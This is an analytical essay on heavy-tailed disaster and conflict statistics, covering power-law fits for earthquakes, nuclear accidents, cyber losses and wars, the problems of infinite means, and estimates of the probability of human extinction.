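Geology indicates roughly where the power law for earthquake sizes bends. The energy of an earthquake depends on the area of fault that slips and how far it slips. The largest earthquake ever measured, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5 and broke about 1,000 km of fault. No known fault is long enough for a magnitude of 10. If the power law didn't bend, almost a third of all earthquakes above magnitude 9.5 would exceed magnitude 10, but the limited length of known faults implies a share close to zero.

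The earthquake record alone would not have established a limit on earthquake size. *Tropical Cyclones as a Critical Phenomenon* (2011) reports that the energies of the largest cyclones depart from a power law, but that the evidence for a similar departure in earthquakes is unclear. Physical limits for single places are also less reliable than the global limit. Before 2011, official Japanese assessments were that earthquakes off the country's north-east coast would be well below magnitude 9. The magnitude 9 earthquake that struck there that year caused the tsunami that flooded the Fukushima nuclear plant.

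### From energy to deaths

An earthquake's energy is a poor guide to its death toll. In 2010, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake killed about 500 people in Chile, while a magnitude 7.0 earthquake that released about 1/500 as much energy killed at least 100,000 in Haiti. The Haitian earthquake struck next to a crowded capital full of weak concrete buildings, while Chile had enforced strict building codes for decades.

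*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) fits power laws to death tolls from 1900 to 2013 in EM-DAT, an international disaster database. For earthquakes with more than 1,000 deaths, α is 0.51, with a standard error of 0.05. For storms with more than 100 deaths, α is 0.65, with a standard error of 0.03. The paper gives both exponents as α + 1.

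The earthquake fit probably overstates the far tail. Its standard error implies that about 100 earthquakes passed the threshold. With an α of 0.51, one in 34 of them, or about three, should have killed a million people or more. None did, and the chance of that would be only about 5% if the fit were correct. The 912 earthquakes in the database killed 2.6 million people altogether.

Chatterjee and Chakrabarti did not compare the power law with a lognormal, and at least one of their standard errors is wrong. They report a standard error of 0.01 for wildfires with more than 50 deaths. But the 146 wildfires killed 3,665 people in total, so at most 73 of them could have killed more than 50, and the standard error must be at least 0.06.

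They also suggest that wars and natural disasters may share a mechanism because their exponents are similar. Similar exponents are weak evidence of this, since many mechanisms produce power laws. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* observes that researchers often treat a model as empirically supported if it reproduces the law.

*Large Variance and Fat Tail of Damage by Natural Disaster* (2014) shows how building quality could affect the tail. In its model, the damage at a site is the value of what stands there multiplied by its vulnerability. If values have a power-law tail with exponent α, and vulnerability is proportional to value to the power η, then damage has a tail exponent of α/(1 + η). If more valuable sites are better protected, η is negative and damage has a lighter tail than value. For example, if α is 0.5 and η is −0.5, the exponent for damage is 1.

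For US tornadoes from 1970 to 2011, the same paper estimates an α of about 1 for deaths and 0.5 for property damage. The difference may arise because people, unlike houses, can take shelter. However, the paper assumed power laws without testing them and left the effect of vulnerability for later work.

### Storms, floods and early warning

Warnings and shelters have saved a great many lives. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr, of comparable strength, killed about 4,000 there in 2007, after the country had built shelters and a warning system. Less than six months later, Cyclone Nargis left about 138,000 people dead or missing in neighbouring Myanmar, where few had received an effective warning.

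Saving lives doesn't necessarily change the exponent. If warnings prevented 90% of the deaths in every storm, α would stay at 0.65, but the rate of storms above any given large toll would fall by 78%, because 10^−0.65 is 0.22. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti show that the ten-year average of disaster deaths has fallen since 1900, but they fitted one exponent to the whole period, so we can't tell from their results whether early warning has made the tail lighter.

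They give no separate exponent for floods, which they include in a combined figure of 0.48 for all 16,295 disasters. That figure also covers droughts and epidemics, so it is not much use for floods. *Indirect identification of damage functions from damage records* (2015) examines 3,469 floods from 1950 to 2008, but measures damage in dollars, which the database gives for only 1,225 of them.

Floods have a physical limit, because only so much rain can fall on the land that drains into a river. Engineers estimate that limit when they design large dams, but they can get it wrong. In 1975 a typhoon brought more rain than the designers of China's Banqiao dam had planned for. The collapse of Banqiao and other dams killed at least 26,000 people, and some estimates that include famine and disease exceed 170,000.

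### Nuclear accidents

The most detailed work on the severity of technological accidents concerns nuclear power. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) lists 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 at reactors, mines, fuel plants and other nuclear facilities. Each accident killed at least one person or caused at least $50,000 in damage. The paper measures severity as cost in 2013 dollars, including clean-up, evacuation, lost output and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death.

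The results therefore mostly reflect financial costs. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), a shorter paper by the same researchers, cites at least 573 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima. Valued at $6 million each, these deaths make up about 2% of the accident's estimated $166 billion cost.

Nuclear accidents costing at least $20 million have become much rarer. The fitted rate fell from about 1.6 a year per 100 reactors in 1970 to 0.2 in 2014. A sudden drop after Chernobyl in 1986 fits the data better than a smooth decline, and there is no significant trend before or after the drop. Wheatley and colleagues put the current rate at 0.2 to 0.3 a year per 100 reactors, or about one accident a year worldwide.

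The distribution of costs also changed around 1980, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in the United States. The median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, perhaps partly because the industry began to report more small accidents. But the costs of the 59 accidents after 1980 have a far heavier tail (α of about 0.55) than those of the 44 before it. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents.

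These figures give an estimate of the risk of another accident as costly as Fukushima, which cost about 8,300 times the $20 million threshold. The share of accidents above the threshold that reach that cost is 8,300^−0.55, or 0.007. With 388 reactors and 0.3 accidents a year per 100 reactors, there are 1.16 accidents a year, so the rate of accidents this costly is 1.16 × 0.007 = 0.0081 a year, a return period of about 120 years. The published version, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), gives a 50% chance of such an accident within 60 to 150 years, which corresponds to a return period of roughly 90 to 220 years.

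Engineers usually estimate nuclear risk by listing the ways a plant could fail and assigning each a probability. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found that losses far above $1 billion had almost no chance of occurring under these estimates, but recorded losses followed a power law with an α of 0.7 and no visible limit.

### Dragon kings

Wheatley and colleagues go further and argue that the largest accidents are too large to fit even the power law. They call these accidents "dragon kings", a term from *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) for extreme events produced by a different mechanism from smaller ones, such as a cascade of failures that operators can no longer stop. If that is right, extrapolating from smaller accidents understates the risk, but there may be some warning before the largest ones.

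The best evidence that giant accidents form a separate cluster comes from radiation releases. Wheatley and colleagues scored the releases from 33 accidents on a logarithmic scale, where each additional unit means ten times more radioactivity. Four accidents score between 7 and 8: Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. The next highest score is 5.2, and even the smallest of the four released more than 100 times as much radioactivity as any of the other accidents. A power law plus a separate cluster of giant accidents fitted the 15 largest releases better than a power law alone (p = 0.04).

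That p-value is probably too low. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) applied the same kind of test to simulated samples of 15 data points with no outliers. The test reported outliers in 16% of samples, when the nominal rate was 10%. Other outlier tests did much worse when the assumed tail was too light. With 30 data points, they found false outliers in 30% to 50% of samples, under conditions where a standard test failed to detect that the assumed tail was wrong half the time.

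The evidence for outliers is weaker when accidents are measured by cost. The three most expensive accidents after 1980 are Fukushima, Chernobyl and a 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan, and testing them as outliers gives p-values around 0.1. The five most expensive have an α of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.19, which is compatible with 0.55. Three Mile Island and Kyshtym released enormous amounts of radioactivity but cost less than $3 billion each, so an accident that is a dragon king in radiation released is not necessarily one in cost.

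### How later data changed the picture

Two of the three researchers later helped build a larger database of about 900 events. In *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) describe it as "of much higher quality". They consider it misleading to count weapons facilities when assessing core damage at commercial plants. Excluding Kyshtym, a weapons facility, would leave three dragon kings.

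The new cost estimates are a bigger problem for the original argument. The estimate for Three Mile Island rose from $2.8 billion to between $110 billion and $225 billion because it now includes safety improvements that regulators demanded around the world. For the same reason, the estimate for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which did not melt the core, is $32 billion to $54 billion. If these costs count, the period before 1980, when both accidents happened, also had a heavy tail, and the claim that one emerged only after Three Mile Island looks doubtful. The 2018 paper notes that one could exclude the improvements because they were beneficial.

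Either way, costs remain very unequal, with Chernobyl, Fukushima and Three Mile Island accounting for about 80% of the total in the new database. It is less clear which curve best describes the costs. When Wheatley and colleagues fitted the original data for the whole period, a lognormal did about as well as two power laws joined together, and a single power law fitted badly.

Near misses give much better evidence about the frequency of meltdowns than the few actual meltdowns do. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) assigns each near miss a probability that it would have led to core damage, adds up these probabilities and divides the total by the years of reactor operation. Ten near misses with a 1 in 1,000 chance each, over 1,000 reactor-years, would give a core damage rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

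By this measure, the US rate of core damage fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to a level close to the engineering estimates. One author works at a Swiss nuclear plant. The paper acknowledges that the method may miss rare events that exceed what a plant was designed to survive, as the Fukushima tsunami did. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) attributes 95% of the risk to external factors and calculates that designs addressing these could cut Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years worldwide.

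### Other industrial accidents

Chatterjee and Chakrabarti estimate an α of 0.81, with a standard error of 0.12, for deaths in a mixed category of accidents that excludes industrial and transport accidents. *Not Normal* cites an α of 1.5 to 2 for the size of power-grid failures. It describes the tails for industrial accidents and oil spills as similar to the tail for nuclear accidents, which has an α of 0.7.

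Chains of failures are a plausible reason for such tails. Mignan, Spada and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of severe accidents in the oil & gas energy sector*, studied 1,187 severe accidents at refineries, tankers and gas networks. Human error was the main starting point, and explosions, fires, leaks and ruptures did most to make accidents worse. If the matrix A contains the chance that each kind of event directly triggers each other kind, the expected number of events in a whole chain comes from

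I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^−1,

where I is the identity matrix. The sum grows rapidly as each event comes close to triggering one more on average, just as outbreaks do when R approaches 1. But the database records at most five or six events per accident, and Mignan and colleagues did not test whether these chains reproduce the distribution of deaths.

### Cyber losses and shared software

Most studies of cyber losses find heavy tails but differ on which distribution fits best. The distributions reviewed in von Skarczinski, Raschke and Teuteberg (2023), *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses of German organisations*, include a power law with an upper limit for data breaches and a generalized Pareto distribution for extreme losses. The reviewed studies used public databases, which tend to miss small incidents and small firms.

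Von Skarczinski and colleagues instead used a telephone survey of 5,000 German organisations, which asked about the costliest attack of the past 12 months. The best fit was a generalized extreme value distribution with a tail that they had modified to fall faster at the far end. It outperformed the lognormal. A survey has the opposite weakness to a database, however. A simple random sample of 5,000 from Germany's 372,599 organisations with ten or more employees would have only about a 1% chance of including the worst-hit one. (This survey did somewhat better by oversampling large firms.)

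Losses at single organisations are also poor evidence of how many organisations one failure can hit. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% annual chance of losing €1 million. If the losses are independent, the annual total will almost always be between €70 million and €130 million. If half the risk instead comes from a program they all use, which fails everywhere once in 200 years on average, the average loss is still €100 million a year, but the total in a year when the program fails is about €10 billion.

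Von Skarczinski and colleagues argue that such links matter little for their results, because basic security stops most mass attacks and extreme losses usually come from attacks on single targets. In their simulations, the links have little effect on one organisation's worst loss in a year, but a larger effect on the worst loss in the whole economy. Their survey also excludes technical malfunctions like the one in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

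### Fewer accidents with the same tail

The table compares the hazards. For deaths, it counts all recorded events, although the fits use only those above a threshold.

| Hazard | α | Events | Known physical limit | Evidence of change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake energy | 0.67 | varies by region | length of faults | none expected |
| Earthquake deaths | 0.51 | 912 | people in the shaken area | exponent not compared over time |
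| Storm deaths | 0.65 | 2,653 | storm energy, people in its path | far fewer deaths in Bangladesh; exponent not compared |
| Flood deaths | no separate estimate | 3,469 floods, 1950–2008 | rainfall, people on low ground | exponent not compared over time |
| Miscellaneous accidents, deaths | 0.81 | 1,062 | people at the site | exponent not compared over time |
| Nuclear accidents, cost | 0.5–0.6 | 59 after 1980 | radioactive material on site, property within reach | much lower rate; heavier tail disputed |
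| Cyber incidents, cost | depends on data and model | 5,000 organisations surveyed | value of everything that relies on the same software | too little consistent data |

The number of accidents can fall while the risk of a very large one stays the same, because safety measures may work best against small and familiar failures. Suppose new rules prevented 90% of nuclear accidents costing between $20 million and $1 billion, but none of the larger ones. With an α of 0.55, the number of accidents would fall by 80%, but each remaining accident would be five times as likely to cost as much as Fukushima, so the annual risk of another Fukushima would not change. If the rules instead prevented 80% of accidents of every size, the total would fall just as much and α would stay the same, but the risk of another Fukushima would fall by 80%.

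## Expected losses when the fitted tail has no finite mean

Governments often compare risks by expected deaths, which are the average toll per event multiplied by the event rate. Most curves fitted to wars and epidemics have an α below 1, which makes their average toll infinite. No event can kill more people than are alive, so the true average must be finite, but the records contain very little information about its value.

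### What an infinite mean does to data

If tolls follow a power law that starts at 10,000 deaths with an α of 0.5, the median event kills 40,000 people. The largest of n tolls grows in proportion to n^(1/α), and Corral notes that their sum does too when α is below 1. The average therefore grows in proportion to n^(1/α − 1). With an α of 0.5, ten times as much data typically gives an average ten times as high.

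| Events recorded | Typical average toll |
|---|---|
| 10 | 350,000 |
| 100 | 3.5 million |
| 1,000 | 35 million |

The events are equally dangerous in every row. The average rises because a longer record has more chances to include a giant event, and an analyst who averaged ever longer records could mistake the rise for a trend toward deadlier events. If α were 2, the average would settle near 20,000.

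Even a simple calculation can produce an infinite mean. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) give the example of dividing 1 by a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They also distinguish an infinite mean from one that does not exist. The Cauchy distribution, for example, has no mean because its tails are equally heavy on both sides of zero, so calculating one would require subtracting one infinite quantity from another. The sample average never settles in either case, but it tends to rise when the mean is infinite and jumps up and down for the Cauchy distribution.

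Death tolls can't be negative, so their fitted mean can be infinite but not undefined, though Taleb loosely calls the mean for wars "undefined". But if a policy might save or cost lives, and the numbers saved and lost both have an α below 1, the expected net number of lives saved is undefined.

### How the cap sets the answer

Now suppose that the same power law stops at 8 billion deaths, roughly the world's population. Call the lower limit L and the cap H. With an α of 0.5, the probability density is proportional to x^−1.5, so the mean is

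∫ x·x^−1.5 dx / ∫ x^−1.5 dx = √(LH),

with both integrals running from L to H. For 10,000 and 8 billion, this is 8.9 million.

Only about 1 in 94 of these events kills more than 73 million people, Cirillo and Taleb's toll for the Second World War, but those events contribute 91% of the mean. A record of wars up to that size would cover only the part of the curve that contributes the other 9%.

Lowering the cap a hundredfold, to 80 million, lowers the mean tenfold. The table shows how the effect of the cap depends on α.

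| α | Mean with a cap of 80 million | Cap of 800 million | Cap of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 23 million |
| 0.5 | 890,000 | 2.8 million | 8.9 million |
| 0.7 | 320,000 | 670,000 | 1.4 million |
| 1.5 | 29,700 | 29,900 | 30,000 |

When α is below 1, the mean depends heavily on both the cap and α, and small samples leave α uncertain by 0.1 or more. The cap hardly affects the mean when α is 1.5.

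The mean also depends on how the analyst imposes the cap. The calculation above discards events with more than 8 billion deaths and spreads their probability over the rest of the curve. If each of them instead counts as 8 billion deaths, the mean doubles to 17.9 million, although this changes only 1 event in 900. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, warn that results often vary greatly with how such a tail is cut off or tapered.

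### Cirillo and Taleb's shadow mean

Cirillo and Taleb impose the cap with a transformation that makes the curve bend smoothly as it approaches world population. They call the resulting average the shadow mean, because it isn't visible in the data. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a lower limit L and set H to the present world population.
2. Replace each toll Y with Z = L − H·ln((H − Y)/(H − L)). Small tolls barely change, but Z goes to infinity as Y approaches H.
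3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the values of Z. They have no upper limit, so an infinite mean for Z involves no contradiction.
4. Convert back to deaths with Y = H − (H − L)·exp(−(Z − L)/H), and average over the fitted distribution.

The average is

E[Y] = L + (H − L)·e^c·c^α·Γ(1 − α, c), where c = ασ/H.

σ is the fitted scale, and Γ(1 − α, c) is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^−α·e^−t from c to infinity. For the invented power law with a cap of 8 billion, this method gives a mean of 15.8 million, which falls between the 8.9 million and 17.9 million from the simpler methods.

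The table lists the published results and the values calculated from the formula with the published parameters. Cirillo and Taleb scaled war tolls, but not epidemic tolls, to today's population.

| Events | Average of recorded tolls | Published shadow mean | Formula with the published parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars above 145,000 deaths | 17.7 million | 36.9 million | 30.5 million |
| Epidemics above 200,000 deaths | 13.9 million | 20.1 million | about 57 million |

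The figure for wars seems to use an α of 0.6 instead of the fitted 0.63, and this rounding raises the mean by a fifth. The discrepancy for epidemics is larger. Cirillo and Taleb report a scale of 1.17 million for the 25 epidemics above the threshold, but the formula gives their tail mean of 20.1 million with a scale of about 211,000, which describes all 72 epidemics. If they used the smaller scale, their overall mean of 7 million deaths per epidemic should be about 20 million.

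Even with the calculation corrected, these estimates are very imprecise. Changing ξ by one standard error in either direction, with the scale unchanged, gives estimates of 22 to 42 million for wars and 14 to 147 million for epidemics. Taleb also reports another fit to the war data, whose mean above 50,000 deaths is 3.7 times the recorded average, compared with 2.9 times in the paper on wars.

The estimated mean for wars depends on the cap placed on deaths. Cirillo and Taleb argue that the exact cap matters little, since raising it from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increases the mean only from 36.9 million to 40.4 million. This shows that errors in world population are unimportant, but the largest possible war might kill far fewer people than everyone alive. The worst on their list, the wars of the Three Kingdoms in third-century China, killed about 19% of humanity. With a cap of 20% of the world's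 population and the same parameters, the mean falls to about 19 million, close to the recorded average.

Corral objects that the transformation makes no practical difference to the fit. It raises the toll of the Black Death from 137.5 million to 138.7 million and changes smaller tolls even less, so the fitted curve is practically the same as an ordinary power law over the whole range of the data. Cirillo and Taleb's own estimate of ξ for wars barely changes, from 1.587 before the transformation to 1.592 after it.

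The objection is correct, but it doesn't make the method wrong. The transformation prevents the model from predicting more deaths than there are people, but how the real curve bends between 140 million deaths and 8 billion remains an assumption. The shadow mean still supports the useful conclusion that the average of a short record is usually too low. In the invented example, 100 events would typically average less than 3 million deaths, although the true mean is 8.9 million.

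### The dismal theorem

A cap on losses doesn't guarantee a finite expected cost, because the harm from each further loss may grow without limit as the cap approaches. The economist Martin Weitzman built an argument on this in 2009, mainly about climate change, and called it the dismal theorem. It has four premises:

1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are. In a standard formula, its value is proportional to C^−η, where C is consumption. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.
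2. Nobody knows how widely future growth in consumption could vary, and there is only limited data from which to learn it. This uncertainty turns a bell curve for growth into a curve with power-law tails.
3. Growth acts on the logarithm of consumption. A fall of y or more in that logarithm has a probability roughly proportional to y^−k, for some k, while the value of an extra unit rises as e^(ηy).
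4. Consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

The exponential rise in the value of consumption always outpaces the power-law fall in probability. If k is 3 and η is 2, going from a 99% fall in consumption to a 99.99% fall doubles y, which makes the outcome 8 times less likely but an extra unit of consumption 10,000 times as valuable. The expected value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and a cost-benefit analysis would imply that people should give up almost everything they have now to secure it.

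William Nordhaus replied in 2009 that the choice of distribution is important but that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The tail must be heavy enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit. Anyone with such preferences would spend almost any amount to remove a tiny chance of ruin, and societies don't treat asteroid risk that way. If the value of an extra unit has an upper limit, the expected loss is no longer infinite.

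Economists know this problem from the St. Petersburg lottery, which pays 2ⁿ dollars with probability 2^−n and so has an infinite expected payoff. Chen and Wang recount Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 solution, which was to value money by its logarithm. This gives the lottery a finite value, but prizes that grow faster can make the expected logarithm infinite too. Only a bounded utility function gives every such lottery a finite value.

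People's choices about their own safety suggest that such a limit exists. Someone who accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for $1,000 implicitly values their life at $10 million. At that rate, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, and removing a one-in-a-million annual chance that everyone dies would be worth $80 billion a year. Both figures are finite, although they leave out future generations.

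Weitzman anticipated this reply. He set a minimum level of consumption that depended on the value of avoiding extinction, by analogy with the value of a life, and showed that the answer grows without limit as that value rises. He argued that replacing infinity with a large number doesn't help much if nobody knows the number. This seems right, but it is a weaker claim than the theorem's name suggests.

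The economist Robert Pindyck wrote in 2011 that, with a limit on the value of consumption, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending on prevention than a heavy-tailed one, because it can put more probability on moderately terrible outcomes. The theorem also concerns the value of a unit of consumption guaranteed in every possible future, which no policy can offer.

The theorem does not apply if a forecaster counts every death equally, because the death toll cannot exceed the population and so expected deaths are finite. Expected harm can be infinite only if harm grows without limit as the number of survivors approaches zero.

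### When sharing losses makes everyone worse off

Insurance works by averaging. If 100 towns split their independent losses equally, each pays a hundredth of the total, and that share normally varies much less than one town's own loss. When the losses have an infinite mean, sharing them can instead raise every town's chance of a large payment.

Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, traces this result to a 2002 proof for two power-law losses with an α of 0.5. That case has an exact formula. If the smallest possible loss is 1, a town on its own loses more than t with probability 1/√t. If two towns split their losses, each loses more than t with probability √(2t − 1)/t, which is higher for every t above 1. For example, the probability of losing more than 100 rises from 10% to 14.1%.

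*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) extends the result to any number of independent power-law losses with the same α of 1 or less, however the participants divide them. The result requires no assumption about attitudes to risk, so anyone who prefers smaller losses should refuse to share.

If n towns share their losses equally, each pays the average. A single loss of about nt is enough to push that average above a high level t. Any of the n losses could be that large, and each is n^−α times as likely to exceed nt as to exceed t. Sharing therefore multiplies a town's probability of paying more than t by about n^(1 − α). With 100 towns, a very large payment becomes ten times as likely if α is 0.5, but one hundredth as likely if α is 2.

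Chen and colleagues modelled a market in which participants can trade such losses. In equilibrium they may swap entire losses, but they never split them. They can still gain by selling losses to outsiders who tolerate more risk. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the conclusion reverses for profits, which could explain why venture capital firms spread their money over many start-ups even if they don't mind risk.

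How often real losses meet these conditions is less certain. Chen and Wang cite a study of banks' losses from fraud, errors and system failures, in which the estimated α was below 1 in six of eight lines of business but significantly below 1 in only two. Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, prove that two distributions can have the same tail even though sharing always increases risk for one and not always for the other. They also construct a case in which sharing doesn't always increase risk over short periods but does over long ones.

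Chen and colleagues show that when losses have a finite cap, sharing them still raises the chance of exceeding any amount up to the cap multiplied by the smallest share. Above that amount, sharing can lower the chance. Suppose 100 insurers each face an independent loss of at least €1 million, with an α of 0.5 and a cap of €100 billion. An insurer fails if its payment exceeds its capital.

| Capital of each insurer | Chance of failure alone | Chance of failure when sharing equally |
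|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | 3.2% | 31% |
| €5 billion | 1.4% | less than 0.1% |

When losses are capped, sharing them therefore greatly benefits well-capitalised insurers but severely harms those with little capital. An insurer can also protect itself by lowering the maximum payment in each policy, but the victims or the government must then bear the remaining losses.

### What decision-makers can use instead of the mean

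The probability that a death toll exceeds a given size is finite whatever the value of α. But a single probability, such as the chance of more than a million deaths, doesn't distinguish a toll of 1.1 million from one of 1 billion. Reporting probabilities for several sizes mostly solves this, although estimates for tolls larger than any on record still depend on the fitted curve.

A quantile gives the toll for a chosen probability. The 99% quantile, for instance, is the toll that only 1 event in 100 exceeds. It suits decisions about capacity, such as how many hospital beds to keep in reserve, but it is very sensitive to α. For the uncapped power law that starts at 10,000 deaths, the 99% quantile is 100 million if α is 0.5 and 7.2 million if α is 0.7. It also doesn't show how severe the worst 1% of events are. Banks and insurers often measure that with expected shortfall, the average loss beyond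 a quantile, but expected shortfall is infinite whenever the mean is. Chen and Wang suggest averaging between two quantiles, such as 99% and 99.9%. That average is always finite because it excludes events beyond the upper quantile.

A capped mean is still useful for comparing policies if the analyst states the cap and how they imposed it. A policy that halves the rate of events of every size halves expected deaths under any cap, but the cap matters when a policy affects some sizes more than others. In the invented example with a cap of 8 billion, events with fewer than a million deaths make up 90% of all events but only 1% of expected deaths, so preventing all of them would appear to achieve almost nothing. With a cap of 80 million, they account for about 10% of expected deaths. Publishing results for several caps shows whether the ranking of policies depends on the cap, but not which cap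 is right.

Two options can be compared without a mean if one has a lower toll at every quantile, because that option is better under any valuation that prefers fewer deaths. When neither option is lower at every quantile, Chen and Wang propose adding up the differences between the two across all quantiles, which can give a finite answer even when both means are infinite. The rule fails when the differences in the far tail grow too fast for the sum to be finite.

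For risks that are both extreme and able to spread through a whole system, Cirillo and Taleb recommend precaution, which means acting early instead of waiting for a reliable estimate of the average. This makes sense when early action is cheap and reversible, as in the first days of contact tracing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle rule out every option, because regulation creates risks too. A ban on research with dangerous viruses, for example, might prevent a laboratory leak but delay a vaccine. The principle also doesn't specify how much to spend, so a government with several such risks and one budget still has to estimate how likely each one is.

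## Estimates for events larger than any on record

The probability of a war that kills everyone can only be estimated with a model, because no such war has happened. Estimates range from more than 1% a century to less than one in 100 billion, even though they start from similar casualty records.

### Extending the power law to 8 billion deaths

The simplest method follows the curve for interstate wars all the way out. Clauset's fit has an α of 0.53 above 7,061 battle deaths, and 51 of the 95 wars pass that threshold. The chance that a war kills 8 billion people in battle is therefore

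(51/95) × (8,000,000,000/7,061)^−0.53 = 0.00033,

or about 1 in 3,000. Braumoeller's own power law gives almost the same answer, at least 1 in 3,300 per war, according to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a profile that the researcher Stephen Clare wrote for a careers advice organisation. With 52.4 new wars a century, the chance of at least one such war is 1.7%. The table moves α by two standard errors in each direction.

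| α | Chance per war | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1 in 430 | 11.5% |
| 0.53 | 1 in 3,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.67 | 1 in 21,000 | 0.25% |

The highest estimate is nearly 50 times the lowest. For a war as large as the Second World War, the same change in α gives estimates between 14% and 74%, only about a fivefold difference.

These figures also leave out civilian deaths. If one civilian died for every soldier, a war with 4 billion battle deaths would kill everyone, and the middle estimate would rise to 2.5%.

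A cruder method gives a similar result. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* covers disasters of all kinds and finds that, above a death rate of 1%, their frequency is inversely proportional to the death rate. Disasters that kill 10% of people happen about 0.002 times a year. Extending this relationship to 100% would give 0.0002 a year, or 2% a century. The agreement adds little confidence, because both methods extend a straight line far beyond the data.

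### Whether the curve reaches that far

Clare had earlier used Braumoeller's figure to forecast the risk up to 2100, after doubling it to allow for civilian deaths. He gave a 35% weight to the view that wars still begin at their historical rate, and 65% to the view that there is a durable peace, in which wars begin 80% less often and are half as likely to kill everyone. This put the risk at just under 1%. One critic objected that a war would be unlikely to continue after killing 90% of the population.

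Clare and Rani Martin then examined the extrapolation and found seven works that fitted a power law to battle deaths. Only two of these had tried other curves, and in both, some alternatives also fitted well. They also considered an argument by Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky that the largest wars are rarer than a power law predicts. The proposed explanations are that as a war draws in more people, public pressure to end it grows, and the alliances and fronts become too complex to manage. The evidence for this argument came from only 13 wars, and Clare and Martin did not find the explanations fully convincing.

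Clare and Martin asked whether weapons limit how many people a war can kill. They could not rule out that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or autonomous weapons could kill everyone, which nineteenth-century armies could not have done.

That is a reason to think extinction is possible, but it doesn't support the power law's probability for it. With an α of 0.53, the power law implies that 30% of wars that kill at least 800 million people in battle go on to kill at least 8 billion, and that 30% of those kill at least 80 billion. Because 80 billion deaths are impossible, the true probabilities must fall below the power law's by that point, and they could well do so at smaller death tolls. A war that already involved the whole world would have nobody left to draw in, much like the large civil wars that Clauset and colleagues studied.

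In the later profile, Clare calls 1.5% a century too high, partly because leaders would have an enormous incentive to stop fighting before everyone was dead. Clare estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance that war will directly cause an existential catastrophe, which includes permanent damage to humanity's prospects as well as extinction.

### Fits to the deadliest years

Grilo measures severity by the share of humanity that conflicts kill in one year. A century-long war could kill 8 billion people without causing extinction, because births would replace many of the dead.

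Grilo first analysed combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014, assuming one civilian death for each combatant death. Grilo then fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest 10% of years and took the median result of the 100 best fits. This gave an annual extinction probability of 6 × 10^−14, or once in about 16 trillion years.

*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), Grilo's second analysis, uses a longer record that covers 1400 to 2000 and includes civilian deaths. This time Grilo also fitted power laws to smaller and smaller sets of the deadliest years.

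| Years in the fit | Smallest share of humanity killed in a year | Annual probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 287 | 0.03% | about 1 in 8,000 |
| 132 | 0.1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 32 | about 0.4% | about 1 in 110 billion |

The first row matches Clare's forecast of just under 1% by 2100. The last is so low because the curve drops steeply among the 32 worst years. They imply an α of about 4, so a year with ten times the death rate is 10,000 times less likely. A death rate of 100% is 250 times 0.4%, and 250^−4 is about 1 in 4 billion.

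Grilo considers 32 points a sufficient sample, but they probably amount to little more than one independent observation. In about 30 of the 601 years, conflicts killed at least 0.6% of humanity, and Grilo attributes the highest values to the Thirty Years' War, which spans 31 calendar years. A long war with a similar toll every year produces a cluster of nearly equal points, which looks like a steep tail.

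The ranking of years also depends on a correction for missing deaths. Grilo multiplied the recorded tolls for 1400 by 25 and those for the start of the Thirty Years' War by about 12. These factors come from guesses by Peter Brecke, who built the dataset and called them "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Without the correction, the deadliest years are those of the world wars.

Grilo also repeated the exercise with 111 types of curve on the longer record. The median probability of extinction was zero, but the 95th percentile was 5% a year. Values this high are possible because the software compares each curve with a histogram of about eight bars, all within the range of the data. A curve can match those bars fairly well and still assign half its probability to extinction.

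The ordinary power law gave a higher estimate than the generalized Pareto distribution in the first analysis (0.012% a year against zero) and a lower one in the second (practically zero against 0.035%).

### Terrorist attacks and epidemics

For terrorism, Grilo again finds an astronomically low probability, and in this case a plain power law also gives a very low one. With Clauset and Woodard's α of 1.4 and 994 attacks above the threshold in 40 years, the power law puts the chance of an attack that kills 8 billion people at about 1 in 120 billion a year.

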